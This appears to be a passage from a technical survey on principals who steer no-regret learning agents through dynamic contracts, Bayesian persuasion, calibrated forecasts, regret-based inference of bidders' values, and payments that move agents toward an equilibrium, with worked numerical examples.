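To find such contracts, Guruganesh and colleagues fix the order in which the agent plays its actions, then solve a linear program that maximises the principal's profit. The variables, all nonnegative, are the length of each step and the total payment offered for each outcome during that step. The lengths must add up to 1, and each action must have the best record at both the start and the end of its step. For a free fall, they also require all payments after the first step to be zero. During a free fall each action's record drops by its cost, so the agent can only move to cheaper actions. With n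 actions there are at most 2ⁿ such orders, or 16 here, so a computer can check them all.

The program for the order "action 4, then action 3" is small enough to solve by hand. The table compares its solutions with the best static contract.

| Plan | Share of rounds in action 4 | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Static: pay 1.14 for an outcome worth 2 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Free fall: pay 6 for an outcome worth 1 and 14 for one worth 2, then nothing | 0.077 | 0.752 |
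| Pay 0.95 for an outcome worth 1 and 1.37 for one worth 2, then 0.80 for one worth 2 | 0.487 | 0.765 |

The agent ends with nothing under all three plans, so the principal collects the entire welfare and wants the agent to play action 4 for as long as possible. Once a free fall begins, action 2 gains 0.2 per round on action 3 because it costs less, so the principal must first give action 3 a large lead, which leaves little time for action 4. Under the last plan, the principal continues to pay 0.80 for the best outcome. Action 3 produces that outcome 25 percentage points more often than action 2, which is worth 0.2 to the agent and exactly offsets its higher cost.

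With linear contracts, paying the agent while it moved down to lower actions was wasteful. Here the principal can use one set of payments to get action 4 and another to hold the agent at action 3. The gain is less than 2 per cent in this example, and it is unclear how large it can be in others. Guruganesh and colleagues don't know whether any algorithm can compute the best dynamic contract in general, because they have no limit on how long or complicated the sequence of actions may need to be.

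### Agents that forget

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies games with payoff tables. The agent may remember only the last m rounds, and it plays the action that would have earned the most over those rounds. The three-action contract fits this model if the principal chooses each round between giving away the whole reward and paying nothing.

In this example, the deadline stops being a problem if the agent forgets old rounds. Let m be 600, and let the principal repeatedly give away the whole reward for 400 rounds and then pay nothing for 400. Once this cycle is established, the agent makes a high effort for the first 200 unpaid rounds and a moderate effort for the other 200. The principal earns 200 + 100 = 300 every 800 rounds, an eighth more than with the static contract, and can repeat the cycle forever. Because old rounds drop out of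 the agent's memory, rebuilding goodwill takes no longer late in the game than early on.

Because its memory is short, the agent averages zero per round over the cycle, although a moderate effort in every round would have earned it 1/12. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T, which an agent with full memory and a no-regret algorithm would avoid.

Ahmadi and colleagues give an exact method for finding the best plan when the game or the memory is small. For longer memories, they show that a short repeating cycle can earn at least a constant fraction of the best possible payoff.

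### Hidden types, wrong beliefs and teams

Guruganesh and colleagues also left open what happens with a team of learning agents, or with a learning agent that has a hidden type, such as a private cost of effort. In most later work on hidden types, the principal learns and the agent best responds to each offer. Past rounds don't affect such an agent's choices, so the principal can't build up goodwill to use later and instead aims to approach the best fixed contract. In *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026), the agent has two actions and a hidden cost per unit of effort. Each contract separates the types that work hard from those that don't, so the principal has to learn where to put the threshold.

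More outcomes make this kind of learning slower. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) prove in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* that with m outcomes the principal's regret is of order T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. With two outcomes this is T^(2/3), the rate that Dütting and colleagues report for linear contracts. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the rate gives a regret of about 10,000 with two outcomes and 63,000 with four.

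The agent may also be strategic. In *Learning to Lead* (2025), the principal learns to set incentives for agents with private types who may try to mislead it. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), the agent plans ahead while exploring a problem that may be hard. The principal still offers a larger share early on, as in a free fall, but for a different reason. The agent knows its share will decline, which puts it under time pressure.

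*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that doesn't learn but has a fixed, wrong model of how its actions change the environment. The agent best responds to each contract according to that model. The principal knows the true model and infers the agent's model from its choices, by updating probabilities over a list of candidates. In small simulated problems, where the principal already knew the agent's model, it promised larger payments than it would have promised an agent with correct beliefs, but it paid less and earned more because the agent overestimated how often it would be paid. The principal again profits from the agent's error, but this error never goes away, so the principal doesn't have to time its offers.

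*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a setting where both the principal and the agent learn. The principal first estimates what it must pay to influence the agent and then uses those payments to raise total welfare, which approaches the highest possible level over time. The principal sees the agent's actions and can pay for them directly, so the model has no moral hazard.

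Work on teams is mostly experimental. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), a principal learns linear contracts for several learning agents with different hidden types. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026), the principal also decides whom to recruit, and tests each set of contracts by simulating how the team learns under it. Neither paper derives an optimal sequence of offers like the free fall, so Guruganesh and colleagues' question about teams still seems to be open.

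## An informed principal who sends signals to a learning agent

A principal can also steer an agent without paying it, by controlling what the agent finds out about the world. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in which the principal commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. If the agent learns from experience, the principal can do as well without this commitment, and better against some learning algorithms.

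### Recommending drugs

Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, adapt an example in which a drug company, the principal, seeks approval from a regulator, the agent. One drug in three is good. Suppose the regulator gains 1 by approving a good drug, loses 1 by approving a bad one and gets 0 by rejecting. The company gets 1 for every approval. It commits to a trial, which fixes how often good and bad drugs are recommended for approval.

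| Trial recommends | Share approved | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Every drug | 0 | 0 |
| Good drugs only | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Good drugs and half of the bad ones | 2/3 | 0 |

Under the last trial, half of the recommended drugs are good, so the regulator is indifferent and we assume that it approves. The company can't do better, because the regulator approves only if at least half of the recommended drugs are good, which allows at most one bad drug for each good one. The Stackelberg value, which we now write as U*, is therefore 2/3.

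In general, each signal s leads the agent to a belief μₛ about the state of the world, here the drug's quality. If signal s occurs with probability πₛ, then

U* = max Σₛ πₛ u(μₛ, aₛ), subject to Σₛ πₛ μₛ = μ₀,

where aₛ is a best response to μₛ and μ₀ is the prior, the distribution of states before any signal. The constraint means that the principal can sort the states but can't change how often they occur. In the best trial, the regulator's belief that a drug is good is 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, which averages to 1/3.

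### Learning what a signal means

Tao Lin and Yiling Chen, in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, remove the commitment. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent's algorithm sets the probability of each action for each signal it might receive.
2. The principal chooses a signalling scheme, which gives the probability of each signal in each state. The agent doesn't see the scheme.
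3. Nature draws the state from the prior. The principal sees it and sends a signal, and the agent acts.
4. Both players collect their payoffs, and the agent updates its records.

The agent does not need to know the prior or the scheme. In a single round without commitment, the company would recommend every drug, the regulator would ignore the recommendation, and the company would get a payoff of 0. In the repeated game, each bad drug the company recommends worsens the regulator's record of approving recommended drugs.

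The agent can run a separate copy of its algorithm for each signal, as the buyer in the auctions did for each value. Its contextual regret compares its earnings with those of the best fixed rule that assigns one action to each signal. Contextual swap regret instead uses the best fixed rule for replacing the agent's actions, where each replacement can depend on both the signal and the action played. With k actions and m signals, known algorithms keep contextual regret to order √(kmT) and contextual swap regret to order k√(mT), even under bandit feedback.

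### From learning to approximate best response

Lin and Chen reduce the repeated game to a single round in which the agent best responds only approximately. If the principal uses the same scheme in every round, averaging the agent's probabilities over all T rounds gives one mixed strategy, and the agent's regret per round is exactly the difference between the payoff of a best response and the payoff of this strategy. When that difference is at most δ, the principal earns at least what it would get from the least favourable response whose payoff to the agent is within δ of the best. The principal needs to know the agent's regret bound but not the agent's algorithm.

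If the scheme changes over time, a no-regret agent may be far from a best response to the average scheme. For a no-swap-regret agent, Lin and Chen treat each pair of a signal and an action as one signal of a finer, imaginary scheme. The beliefs for these pairs still average to the prior. Low contextual swap regret means that the agent loses at most δ per round by playing the action named in each pair. The principal therefore earns at most what it would get from the most favourable response that loses the agent no more than δ per round. This holds even if the principal sees the agent's probabilities before it chooses the scheme.

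The remaining step is to measure how much a loss of δ to the agent can matter to the principal. If the agent has no weakly dominated action and every state has positive probability, the answers are:

- Against any contextual no-regret agent, the principal can earn at least U* − O(√(Reg(T)/T)) per round.
- Against any contextual no-swap-regret agent, it can earn at most U* + O(SReg(T)/T) per round.

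Similar bounds hold for payoff tables and contracts, and they give rates for the o(T) terms in the earlier sections. These bounds allow the principal, but not the agent, to have private information. If the agent has private information, as in an auction, the cap requires a stronger notion of regret.

### Why the bounds are not symmetric

The drug example shows where the square root comes from. The company can leave a safety margin by recommending fewer bad drugs, so that a share μ > 1/2 of the recommended drugs are good. It then recommends a share 1/(3μ) of all drugs. Each time the regulator rejects a recommended drug, it loses only 2μ − 1 on average. With a budget of δ per round it can do this in a share δ/(2μ − 1) of rounds, which leaves the company with

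1/(3μ) − δ/(2μ − 1).

A wide margin costs the company recommendations, while a narrow one makes rejections cheap for the regulator. At the best margin the company gets

2/3 − 2√(2δ/3) + δ.

For δ = 0.001, the company should recommend about 46 per cent of the bad drugs instead of half. The regulator can still reject enough drugs to hold approvals to 0.616, so the company loses 0.051 per round when the regulator loses 0.001. Dividing δ by 100 divides the company's loss by about 10.

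In the other direction, the regulator could have rejected everything and earned 0, so its average payoff is at least −δ. Approved bad drugs can therefore outnumber approved good ones by at most δ per round, and total approvals are at most 2/3 + δ. Every approval beyond 2/3 costs the regulator a full point, whereas a rejection close to indifference costs it almost nothing. (The regulator has only two actions, so no regret is again enough for this cap.)

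Lin and Chen prove that the square root is unavoidable, even against no-swap-regret agents. For any strategy of the principal, they construct an agent that expects this strategy and uses half of its allowed regret in the way that hurts the principal most. If the principal departs from the strategy, the agent switches to a standard algorithm. Such an agent is contrived, so the result limits what the principal can guarantee but does not predict the principal's payoff against, say, multiplicative weights.

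The general constants are loose in this example. At δ = 0.001 they allow a loss of 0.33 and a gain of 0.014, compared with actual limits of 0.051 and 0.001. They also grow when some state is rare. The proof moves each belief slightly to make the agent's action strictly best, then adds an extra signal to bring the average belief back to the prior. The extra signal has to occur more often when the prior is nearly certain about some state.

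### Changing the meaning of a signal

Lin and Chen show that a mean-based agent lacks this protection by turning the three-action game of Deng and colleagues into a persuasion problem. Two equally likely states, A and B, replace Top and Bottom. The principal's payoff is listed first, and e is small.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0, e | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| State B | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

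As in the matrix game, U* is 0, because the agent prefers Mid whenever it thinks B is more likely than A.

In the first half of the game, the principal sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B. In the second half, it swaps the signals. Suppose e = 0.1 and the game lasts 2,000 rounds, with each state occurring 500 times in each half. Assume again that the agent always plays the action with the best record for the signal it receives.

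| Signal | Half | State | Rounds | Agent plays | Principal's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | A | 500 | Left | 0 |
| 1 | Second | B | 50 | Left | 0 |
| 1 | Second | B | 450 | Right | 900 |
| 2 | First | B | 500 | Mid | 0 |
| 2 | Second | A | 500 | Mid | 0 |

In the rounds with signal 1, the principal follows the same plan as in the matrix game, where it chose the row itself. Here, half of the states are never useful to the principal, and it sends signal 2 in those states. It therefore earns 0.45 per round instead of 0.9, and this payoff rises towards 1/2 as e shrinks and T grows.

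The agent again ends with a total payoff of 0, with no contextual regret and a contextual swap regret of 450. It would also have earned 0 if the principal had revealed nothing, but 1,100 if the principal had revealed every state. The principal would have earned 0 in both cases.

Lin and Chen's payoff table lists −2 for the principal when the agent plays Mid in state A, but their proof uses 0. With −2, the principal would lose 1,000 over the last 500 rounds, which would wipe out the gain. Adding a third signal fixes the plan. If the principal sends it in state A throughout the second half, the agent soon learns to respond with Left, which causes the principal no loss. The principal again earns 900, and the agent now ends with 550.

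### Forecasts that have to pass a test

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024), written independently, studies a principal who issues probability forecasts, such as a financial analyst who earns a commission on some assets. The state may depend on past states, and the principal knows only its current probability. The agent checks whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. It takes each forecast at face value as long as they pass, and the principal incurs a penalty if they fail.

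In the weather example, tomorrow's weather matches today's with probability 0.8, so a truthful forecaster announces an 80 per cent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 per cent after a dry one. The forecaster could also announce 60 per cent after two thirds of the wet days and one third of the dry ones, and 40 per cent otherwise. It would then rain on 60 per cent of the days with the higher forecast and 40 per cent of the rest, so these forecasts also pass the calibration test. Forecasts of 100 and 0 per cent fail, because a calibrated forecaster can withhold information but cannot claim more certainty than it has.

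Jain and Perchet prove that if the penalty is high enough, the principal's best long-run payoff equals the value of a persuasion problem in which the true probabilities are the states and the test replaces commitment. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass the test, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998, but the payoff they can guarantee is lower.

A mean-based agent ignores the stated probabilities and learns from its own payoffs after each forecast. The principal can also guarantee at least the persuasion value against this agent, and considerably more in the following game.

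| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 2, 8 | 0, 7 | 4, 3 | 2, 0 |
| State 1 | 2, 0 | 4, 3 | 0, 7 | 2, 8 |

The agent prefers action 1 when the probability of state 1 is below 1/4, action 2 when it is between 1/4 and 1/2, action 3 when it is between 1/2 and 3/4, and action 4 when it is above 3/4. The true probability is either 1/5 or 4/5, with equal probability, and the persuasion value is 2.

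In the first half of the game, the principal announces "low" when the probability of state 1 is 20 per cent and "high" when it is 80 per cent, and earns 2 per round. In the second half, it swaps the two words. The overall frequency of state 1 after "low" then rises from 20 per cent and passes 25 per cent one eleventh of the way through the second half. From then on, the agent answers "low" with action 2 while the true probability of state 1 is 80 per cent, so the principal earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 per round. The same happens in reverse after "high". The principal averages 34/11 per round in the second half and 28/11, or about 2.55, over the whole game.

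The agent averages 5 per round, the same as if the principal had revealed nothing and less than the 6.4 it averages under truthful forecasts. Jain and Perchet also prove that an agent who best responds to calibrated forecasts has no regret after any of them. In this game, the principal can therefore get either 2 or 2.55 from agents with the same regret guarantee, depending on whether they check what the forecasts mean.

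### When neither side has a prior

Lin and Chen compare the principal's earnings with what it could get if both sides knew the distribution of states. Camara and colleagues assume no such distribution, so the sequence of states can be arbitrary. In each round the principal commits to a policy, such as a trial or a contract, and the agent sees the policy before it responds. Both learn the state afterwards. The principal wants to do nearly as well as it would have with the best fixed policy in hindsight, given how the agent would have responded to that policy.

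The mechanism makes a calibrated forecast of the state, treats it as a shared prior, and chooses a policy that still works if the agent's response is slightly suboptimal. Because the mechanism ignores the agent's past actions, the agent can't gain by holding out for better terms. The analysis measures the agent's regret separately for each policy. This would rule out a free-fall contract, because an agent that evaluates the unpaid contract separately would soon learn to idle under it.

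But low regret is not enough for the principal's guarantee, because the agent may know more about the states than the principal does. Suppose a third of the drugs are good, the company runs no trial, and the regulator can recognise the good ones. The regulator could approve all the good drugs and an equal number of bad ones, or reject everything. Either way it earns 0, the same as the best fixed response, and it has no swap regret. If it approves that mix of drugs whenever the company sticks to one policy but rejects everything when the company uses the mechanism, the company will regret using the mechanism. Camara and colleagues prove that every mechanism in their drug example can fail in this way against some no-regret agent.

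Such an agent can satisfy its regret requirement without fully using what it knows. The proposed remedy is to require low counterfactual internal regret. If the agent's behaviour under one policy reveals that it can tell two kinds of rounds apart, it must fully use that knowledge under every policy. In the example, the regulator would have to earn 1/3 per round by approving only the good drugs, so both of its patterns would now incur regret.

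If the agent meets this condition and knows no more than the principal, the principal's regret vanishes, though possibly very slowly. One term in the regret bound is of order n·w^(1−n)/T^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of states and w is the spacing of the grid of forecasts. At w = 0.1, going from two states to ten multiplies this term by 500 million. If the agent knows more than the principal, a gap remains, and it would exist even with a shared prior.

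*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) uses two conditions that are easier to state. The agent must have low swap regret for each combination of policy and recommended action. It must also have "no secret information", which means that, given the policy and the recommendation, its actions look almost independent of the state as far as payoffs are concerned. An agent that follows the recommendations meets both conditions. The regulator who recognises good drugs fails the second when it approves them selectively. The paper shows that the swap-regret condition alone can't give the principal its guarantee, even in a simple problem with linear contracts.

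The forecasts only have to be right on average over the rounds in which they lead the principal to offer a given policy and expect a given action, which is a weaker requirement than full calibration. There are far fewer pairs of policies and actions than possible forecasts, so the principal's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states instead of exponentially.

Near-ties, where two actions are almost equally good for the agent, are a further difficulty. Camara and colleagues assume that such actions are also almost equally good for the principal. The drug example breaks this assumption, because at the best trial the regulator is indifferent while the company cares a great deal. For linear contracts and for persuasion with two states, Collina and colleagues replace the assumption with stable policies, under which any response that is much worse for the principal is also noticeably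 worse for the agent. In the drug example, the company would recommend slightly fewer than half of the bad drugs, much as it did to guard against a regulator with some regret. Some games have no near-optimal stable policy, so the mechanism still needs an assumption about near-ties in those games.

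## A principal who does not know what the agent wants

Most of the plans described so far require the principal to know the agent's payoffs, because these determine when the agent switches actions. In practice, the principal may see only what the agent does. A search engine, for example, sees an advertiser's bids but not what a click is worth to the advertiser. If the agent has low regret, the principal can use its play to narrow down its payoffs, though not always enough to steer it.

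### Inferring a value from past bids

Economists usually estimate bidders' values by assuming that the bids form a Nash equilibrium. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that each advertiser has low regret. The paper argues that search advertising changes too quickly for the equilibrium assumption to be realistic, since search terms gain and lose popularity and the platform keeps running experiments.

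Let v be the advertiser's value per click and ε its average regret per day. For each alternative bid b, let ΔP(b) be the number of extra clicks per day that the advertiser would have received by always bidding b, and ΔC(b) the extra amount it would have paid. An analyst who knows the auction rules and everyone's bids can calculate both. The advertiser would have gained v · ΔP(b) − ΔC(b) by switching to b, and this gain can't exceed its regret, so

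v · ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε.

Each alternative bid therefore gives one linear inequality in the two unknowns, v and ε. A bid that would have brought more clicks sets an upper limit on v, because an advertiser with a higher value would regret not buying those clicks. A bid that would have brought fewer clicks sets a lower limit.

Suppose an advertiser changed its bid often and received an average of 100 clicks a day for $90.

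| Alternative bid | Clicks per day | Cost per day | Limit on the value per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $0 | v ≥ 0.90 − ε/100 |
| $0.60 | 60 | $30 | v ≥ 1.50 − ε/40 |
| $1.30 | 140 | $146 | v ≤ 1.40 + ε/40 |
| $2.00 | 160 | $200 | v ≤ 1.83 + ε/60 |

The next table shows which values satisfy all four inequalities at different levels of regret.

| Regret per day | Consistent values per click |
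|---|---|
| $0 | none |
| $2 | $1.45 |
| $6 | $1.35 to $1.55 |
| $20 | $1.00 to $1.90 |
| $60 | $0.30 to $2.83 |

On a graph with value on the horizontal axis and regret on the vertical axis, the consistent pairs form a wedge that widens upwards from its tip at a value of $1.45 and a regret of $2. No value is consistent with a regret below $2, because the advertiser could have bought its 100 clicks for $88 by bidding $0.60 half the time and $1.30 the other half.

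The analyst doesn't know how much regret the advertiser has. One solution, which Hartline describes, is to choose the value that requires the least regret to explain the advertiser's bids. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied this rule to 120 bidders, with possible values from 1 to 60, and found a single least-regret value for all but one of them.

In Microsoft's search advertising data, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40 per cent below their estimated value. In each advertiser's account, some listings (pairings of an ad with a keyword) had almost no regret. A large share had regret well above zero, which the paper interprets as a sign that the advertiser was still learning. Among those, listings with more regret relative to value also had slightly lower bids relative to value, as one would expect if the advertiser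 was still trying out low bids. These results are more mixed than the auction papers discussed earlier suggest when they cite the study as evidence that most bidding has low regret.

Dropping the equilibrium assumption reduces precision only slightly. With N sampled auctions, the estimation error shrinks at a rate of ((log N)/N)^(1/3) under weak assumptions, compared with N^(−1/3) for an earlier method that assumed equilibrium. For a million auctions, the first rate gives an error about 2.4 times as large, ignoring constants.

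Later studies refined the method. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) adapted it to ad impressions that arrive at random and drew the consistent sets for nine of the most active bidders in each of six markets. It notes that the shape of the set can help estimate the learning algorithm as well as the value. Hartline reports that Nisan and Noti (2017) treated values with lower regret as more likely instead of choosing only the tip, and that their predictions beat those of classical models on data from experiments with people. According to the same review, a 2021 method by Noti and Syrgkanis predicted advertisers' behavior after a change in the supply of ads better than classical methods did.

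In these auctions, one number describes the bidder's preferences. In a general game, the agent has a payoff for every pair of actions, and the principal may learn nothing from the agent's past play about the payoffs that matter for the principal's next plan.

### Two agents that play alike

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows how serious this problem is with an example in which the principal faces one of two possible agents. The matching agent prefers Left when the principal plays Up and Right when the principal plays Down. The fixed agent always prefers Right. Each cell below gives the payoff when the agent plays Left, then the payoff when it plays Right.

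| | Principal | Matching agent | Fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal plays Up | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Principal plays Down | 1, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The principal's best option against the fixed agent is to play Down, which earns 0.1 per round. Against the matching agent, the principal can play Up and Down with equal probability. This makes the agent indifferent, and if the agent chooses Left, the principal earns the Stackelberg value of 0.5.

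Now suppose that the matching agent plays Right in every round, as the fixed agent would. The principal must allow for either agent, and to earn close to 0.1 per round against the fixed agent, it must play Down in all but o(T) rounds. But when the principal almost always plays Down, Right is also the matching agent's best fixed action, so the matching agent has no regret. The principal earns about 0.1 per round instead of 0.5, while the matching agent earns almost 1 instead of about 0.5.

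The principal could make the matching agent regret its choice by playing Up in more than half of the rounds. But if the agent turned out to be the fixed one, the principal would earn less than 0.05 per round.

An agent that played Right regardless of the principal's actions would not have low regret against every principal. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar therefore let the agent track how far the principal departs from Down. If the principal plays Up much more often than expected, the agent switches to a standard no-regret algorithm. With this change, the agent has low regret against every sequence of play. For any plan the principal uses, some no-regret agent keeps the principal well below the Stackelberg value in at least one of the two games.

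The proof uses an agent tailored to the principal's plan, so the result limits what a principal can guarantee against all no-regret agents but doesn't predict what the principal would earn against a common algorithm. The difficulty comes from not knowing the agent, since a principal that knew which agent it faced could steer it and get close to the Stackelberg value in either game.

### What the agent's algorithm gives away

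If the principal knows more about the agent's algorithm, it can first learn about the agent's payoffs and then commit to one mixed strategy. It only needs to learn which of the agent's actions is the best response to each mixed strategy the principal could play, not the whole payoff table. These best responses stay the same if we multiply all the agent's payoffs by a positive number, or add a constant to all its payoffs against one of the principal's actions.

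The best commitment usually lies on the border of a region, so the principal needs a safety margin, as the drug company did. Here the margin must also cover errors in the principal's estimate. If the agent's regret is at most f(T), the best margin again leaves a total loss of order √(T · f(T)), plus what the principal loses while learning. If f(T) is √T, the first term is about 31,600 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

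Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give two kinds of algorithm from which the principal can learn the regions in o(T) rounds. In both cases, the principal sees the agent's probabilities as well as its actions.

An agent using an ascent algorithm changes its mixed strategy in a direction that would have raised its payoff against the principal's last mixture. With two actions on each side, the principal can tell from each change which side of the border its mixture was on. Suppose the agent prefers Left when the probability of Up is above 2/3. The principal tries 1/2 and Right becomes more likely, then tries 3/4 and Left becomes more likely. The border must lie between the two, so the principal tries 5/8 next. After ten rounds it knows the border to within 0.001, and nearly all of its loss comes from the safety margin. If the principal has m actions, it can run this search for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs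 of its actions. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar leave open whether a similar method works when the agent has more than two actions.

Mirror ascent is a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. It updates the agent's current probabilities by a rule that depends on the last payoffs, a regularizer and a step size. If the principal knows the regularizer and the step size, it can use the change in probabilities to work out the differences between the payoffs. In the four-round example in the first section, the agent's probabilities for A and B went from 1/2 and 1/2 to 2/3 and 1/3 after round 1. The ratio between them doubled, which at that learning rate means that A's payoff was exactly 1 higher than B's. The principal could learn all the payoff differences it needs by playing each of its own actions once.

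The agent can make this harder by adding random noise to its updates. The principal then has to repeat each action and average the results. It needs on the order of 10,000 rounds to reduce the error to 1 per cent, which is only 1 per cent of a game with a million rounds. The loss from the remaining error is also on the order of 10,000, less than the loss from the safety margin.

The principal can also learn from an agent with low adaptive regret, which means low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of the game. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar cite a 2023 result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli for this. The matching agent could not meet this condition if it always played Right. If the principal played Up for a long stretch, the agent would lose 1 in every round of that stretch by playing Right, and later rounds of Down would not offset that loss.

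In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023), Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang study a related agent that makes calibrated forecasts of the principal's play and best responds to them. They prove that the principal can learn to earn close to the Stackelberg value from this agent, but no more. If the principal repeats a mixture for long enough, the forecasts must approach that mixture, and the principal can then see from the agent's response which action is best against it. For this to work within only part of the game, the forecasts must also be calibrated over shorter stretches. The upper limit follows from the same argument as for low swap regret, with the rounds grouped by forecast instead of by the agent's action.

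### Imitating an agent with other payoffs

Suppose the principal has a prediction of the agent's payoffs, perhaps from a machine-learning model, but doesn't know whether to trust it. Ideally, the principal would earn close to the Stackelberg value if the prediction is accurate and have no regret if it is wrong. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can do both in every game against every no-regret agent. This remains true when only no-swap-regret agents are considered.

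The proof uses an agent that imitates one with different payoffs, which the two agents above can illustrate. Suppose the principal has a correct prediction that it faces the matching agent. The principal plays Up with probability 0.51 and expects the agent to play Left, which would earn the principal 0.49 per round, but the agent plays Right.

This costs the agent only 0.02 per round, so with a regret budget of 1,000 it can continue for 50,000 rounds. Meanwhile the principal earns 0.049 per round, and Down would have earned it 0.1. It has two options:

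- It can give up on the prediction after o(T) rounds. It then misses the Stackelberg value even though the prediction was right.
- It can persist for a fixed share of the game. If the agent really is the fixed one, the principal loses 0.051 in each of these rounds compared with Down, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

For any o(T) number of rounds that the principal is willing to wait, some agent can imitate for longer and still have low regret. Imitation is also profitable in this game, because the agent earns almost 1 per round once the principal gives up and plays Down.

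The principal can increase the agent's loss from imitation. If the principal plays Up with probability 0.75, the matching agent loses 0.5 per round by playing Right, and a budget of 1,000 lasts only 2,000 rounds. But the principal would then earn only 0.25 per round even if the agent cooperated, and it doesn't know the agent's budget.

### What advice still buys

Handina and colleagues find that advice can still help in several ways, one of which is saving time. Against some mean-based agents, the principal needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of its actions to get close to the Stackelberg value. These agents respond to their whole record, so each new test has to outweigh all the earlier ones. If every test makes the game ten times as long, nine tests lengthen a ten-round game to ten billion rounds.

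A principal with an accurate simulator of the agent can restart the simulator from the first round before each test. The number of rounds the principal needs, including simulated ones, then grows only polynomially with the number of actions. The simulator must have low regret at every point after a short initial period. Any error in the strategy the principal finds with the simulator adds directly to the principal's loss.

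In games where each player has two actions, the principal can also check a prediction before relying on it if the agent has low adaptive regret over fairly short stretches. In an example from Handina and colleagues, Up always earns the principal 0, while Down earns 1 if the agent plays Left and −10 if it plays Right. The agent prefers Left when the probability of Up is above 2/3, so the Stackelberg value is 1/3. The predicted threshold is 0.70.

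The principal can test 0.65 and 0.75. The agent plays Right at 0.65 and Left at 0.75, so the border lies between them and the prediction of 0.70 is off by at most 0.05. The principal also tests 0.70, where the agent plays Left, and earns 0.30 per round by staying there. If the agent had played the same action at both 0.65 and 0.75, the principal would have dropped the prediction and used an ordinary no-regret algorithm. Imitation doesn't help this agent, because the agent would have too much regret within a single test.

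Checking a suggested strategy is much less useful in larger games. Handina and colleagues show that in some of them, confirming the suggestion takes as many rounds as finding a good strategy without advice. If each test takes 1,000 rounds and both players have ten actions, either task takes on the order of 100,000 rounds.

The principal can instead aim for a weaker goal. It runs a no-regret algorithm for a while, then follows the advice for a while, and adopts whichever earns more. If the no-regret algorithm seems better, the principal runs it again before adopting it, because trying the advice may have changed the agent's behaviour. Against an agent with low adaptive regret, the principal earns at least as much as in some approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, and more for some agents and some advice. This guarantee is modest, because a coarse correlated equilibrium can be much worse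 for the principal than the Stackelberg value.

### Steering several agents with payments

A principal that can pay the agents can influence them more directly. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study a principal that watches several no-regret agents play a game and wants them to play a particular Nash equilibrium. The principal can add payments but can't fine anyone. Steering the agents would be easy with unlimited money, so the average payment per round must go to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

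The agents' own payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the target equilibrium gives each agent a single action, the payment to agent i is

pᵢ = xᵢ · (α + 1 − Πⱼ xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the probability that agent i plays its target action, the product runs over all the other agents, and α is a small bonus. When everyone plays a definite action, an agent that plays its target action gets α if all the others do the same, and 1 + α if at least one of them doesn't. An agent that plays any other action gets nothing.

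The target action is then better than any other by at least α, whatever the other agents do. If they all play their target actions, this agent's target action is already a best response, and the bonus breaks any tie. If any of them deviates, the payment of 1 offsets the largest possible difference in payoffs. The agents eventually stop deviating, so the principal rarely makes the large payment.

The Stag Hunt is a standard example of a game with a good and a bad equilibrium. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare. The payoffs below come from *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026). The last column adds the payments, without the bonus, when the target is for both hunters to choose Stag.

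| Own action | Other's action | Own payoff | With payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 1 | 1 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 1 |
| Hare | Stag | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hare | Hare | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Without payments, Stag is better only if the other hunter chooses it with probability above 2/3. If both hunters start with even probabilities and use multiplicative weights, they therefore settle on Hare and get 0.6 each. With payments, Stag always yields 1 and Hare yields at most 0.7, so each round in which a hunter plays Hare adds at least 0.3 to that hunter's expected regret.

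Over a million rounds, multiplicative weights has regret of at most about 1,665. Each hunter is therefore expected to choose Hare in at most about 5,550 rounds. The principal pays a hunter only when the other chooses Hare, so the expected payment to each is at most about 5,550, or less than 0.006 per round. Each hunter's own payoff rises from 0.6 to nearly 1 per round.

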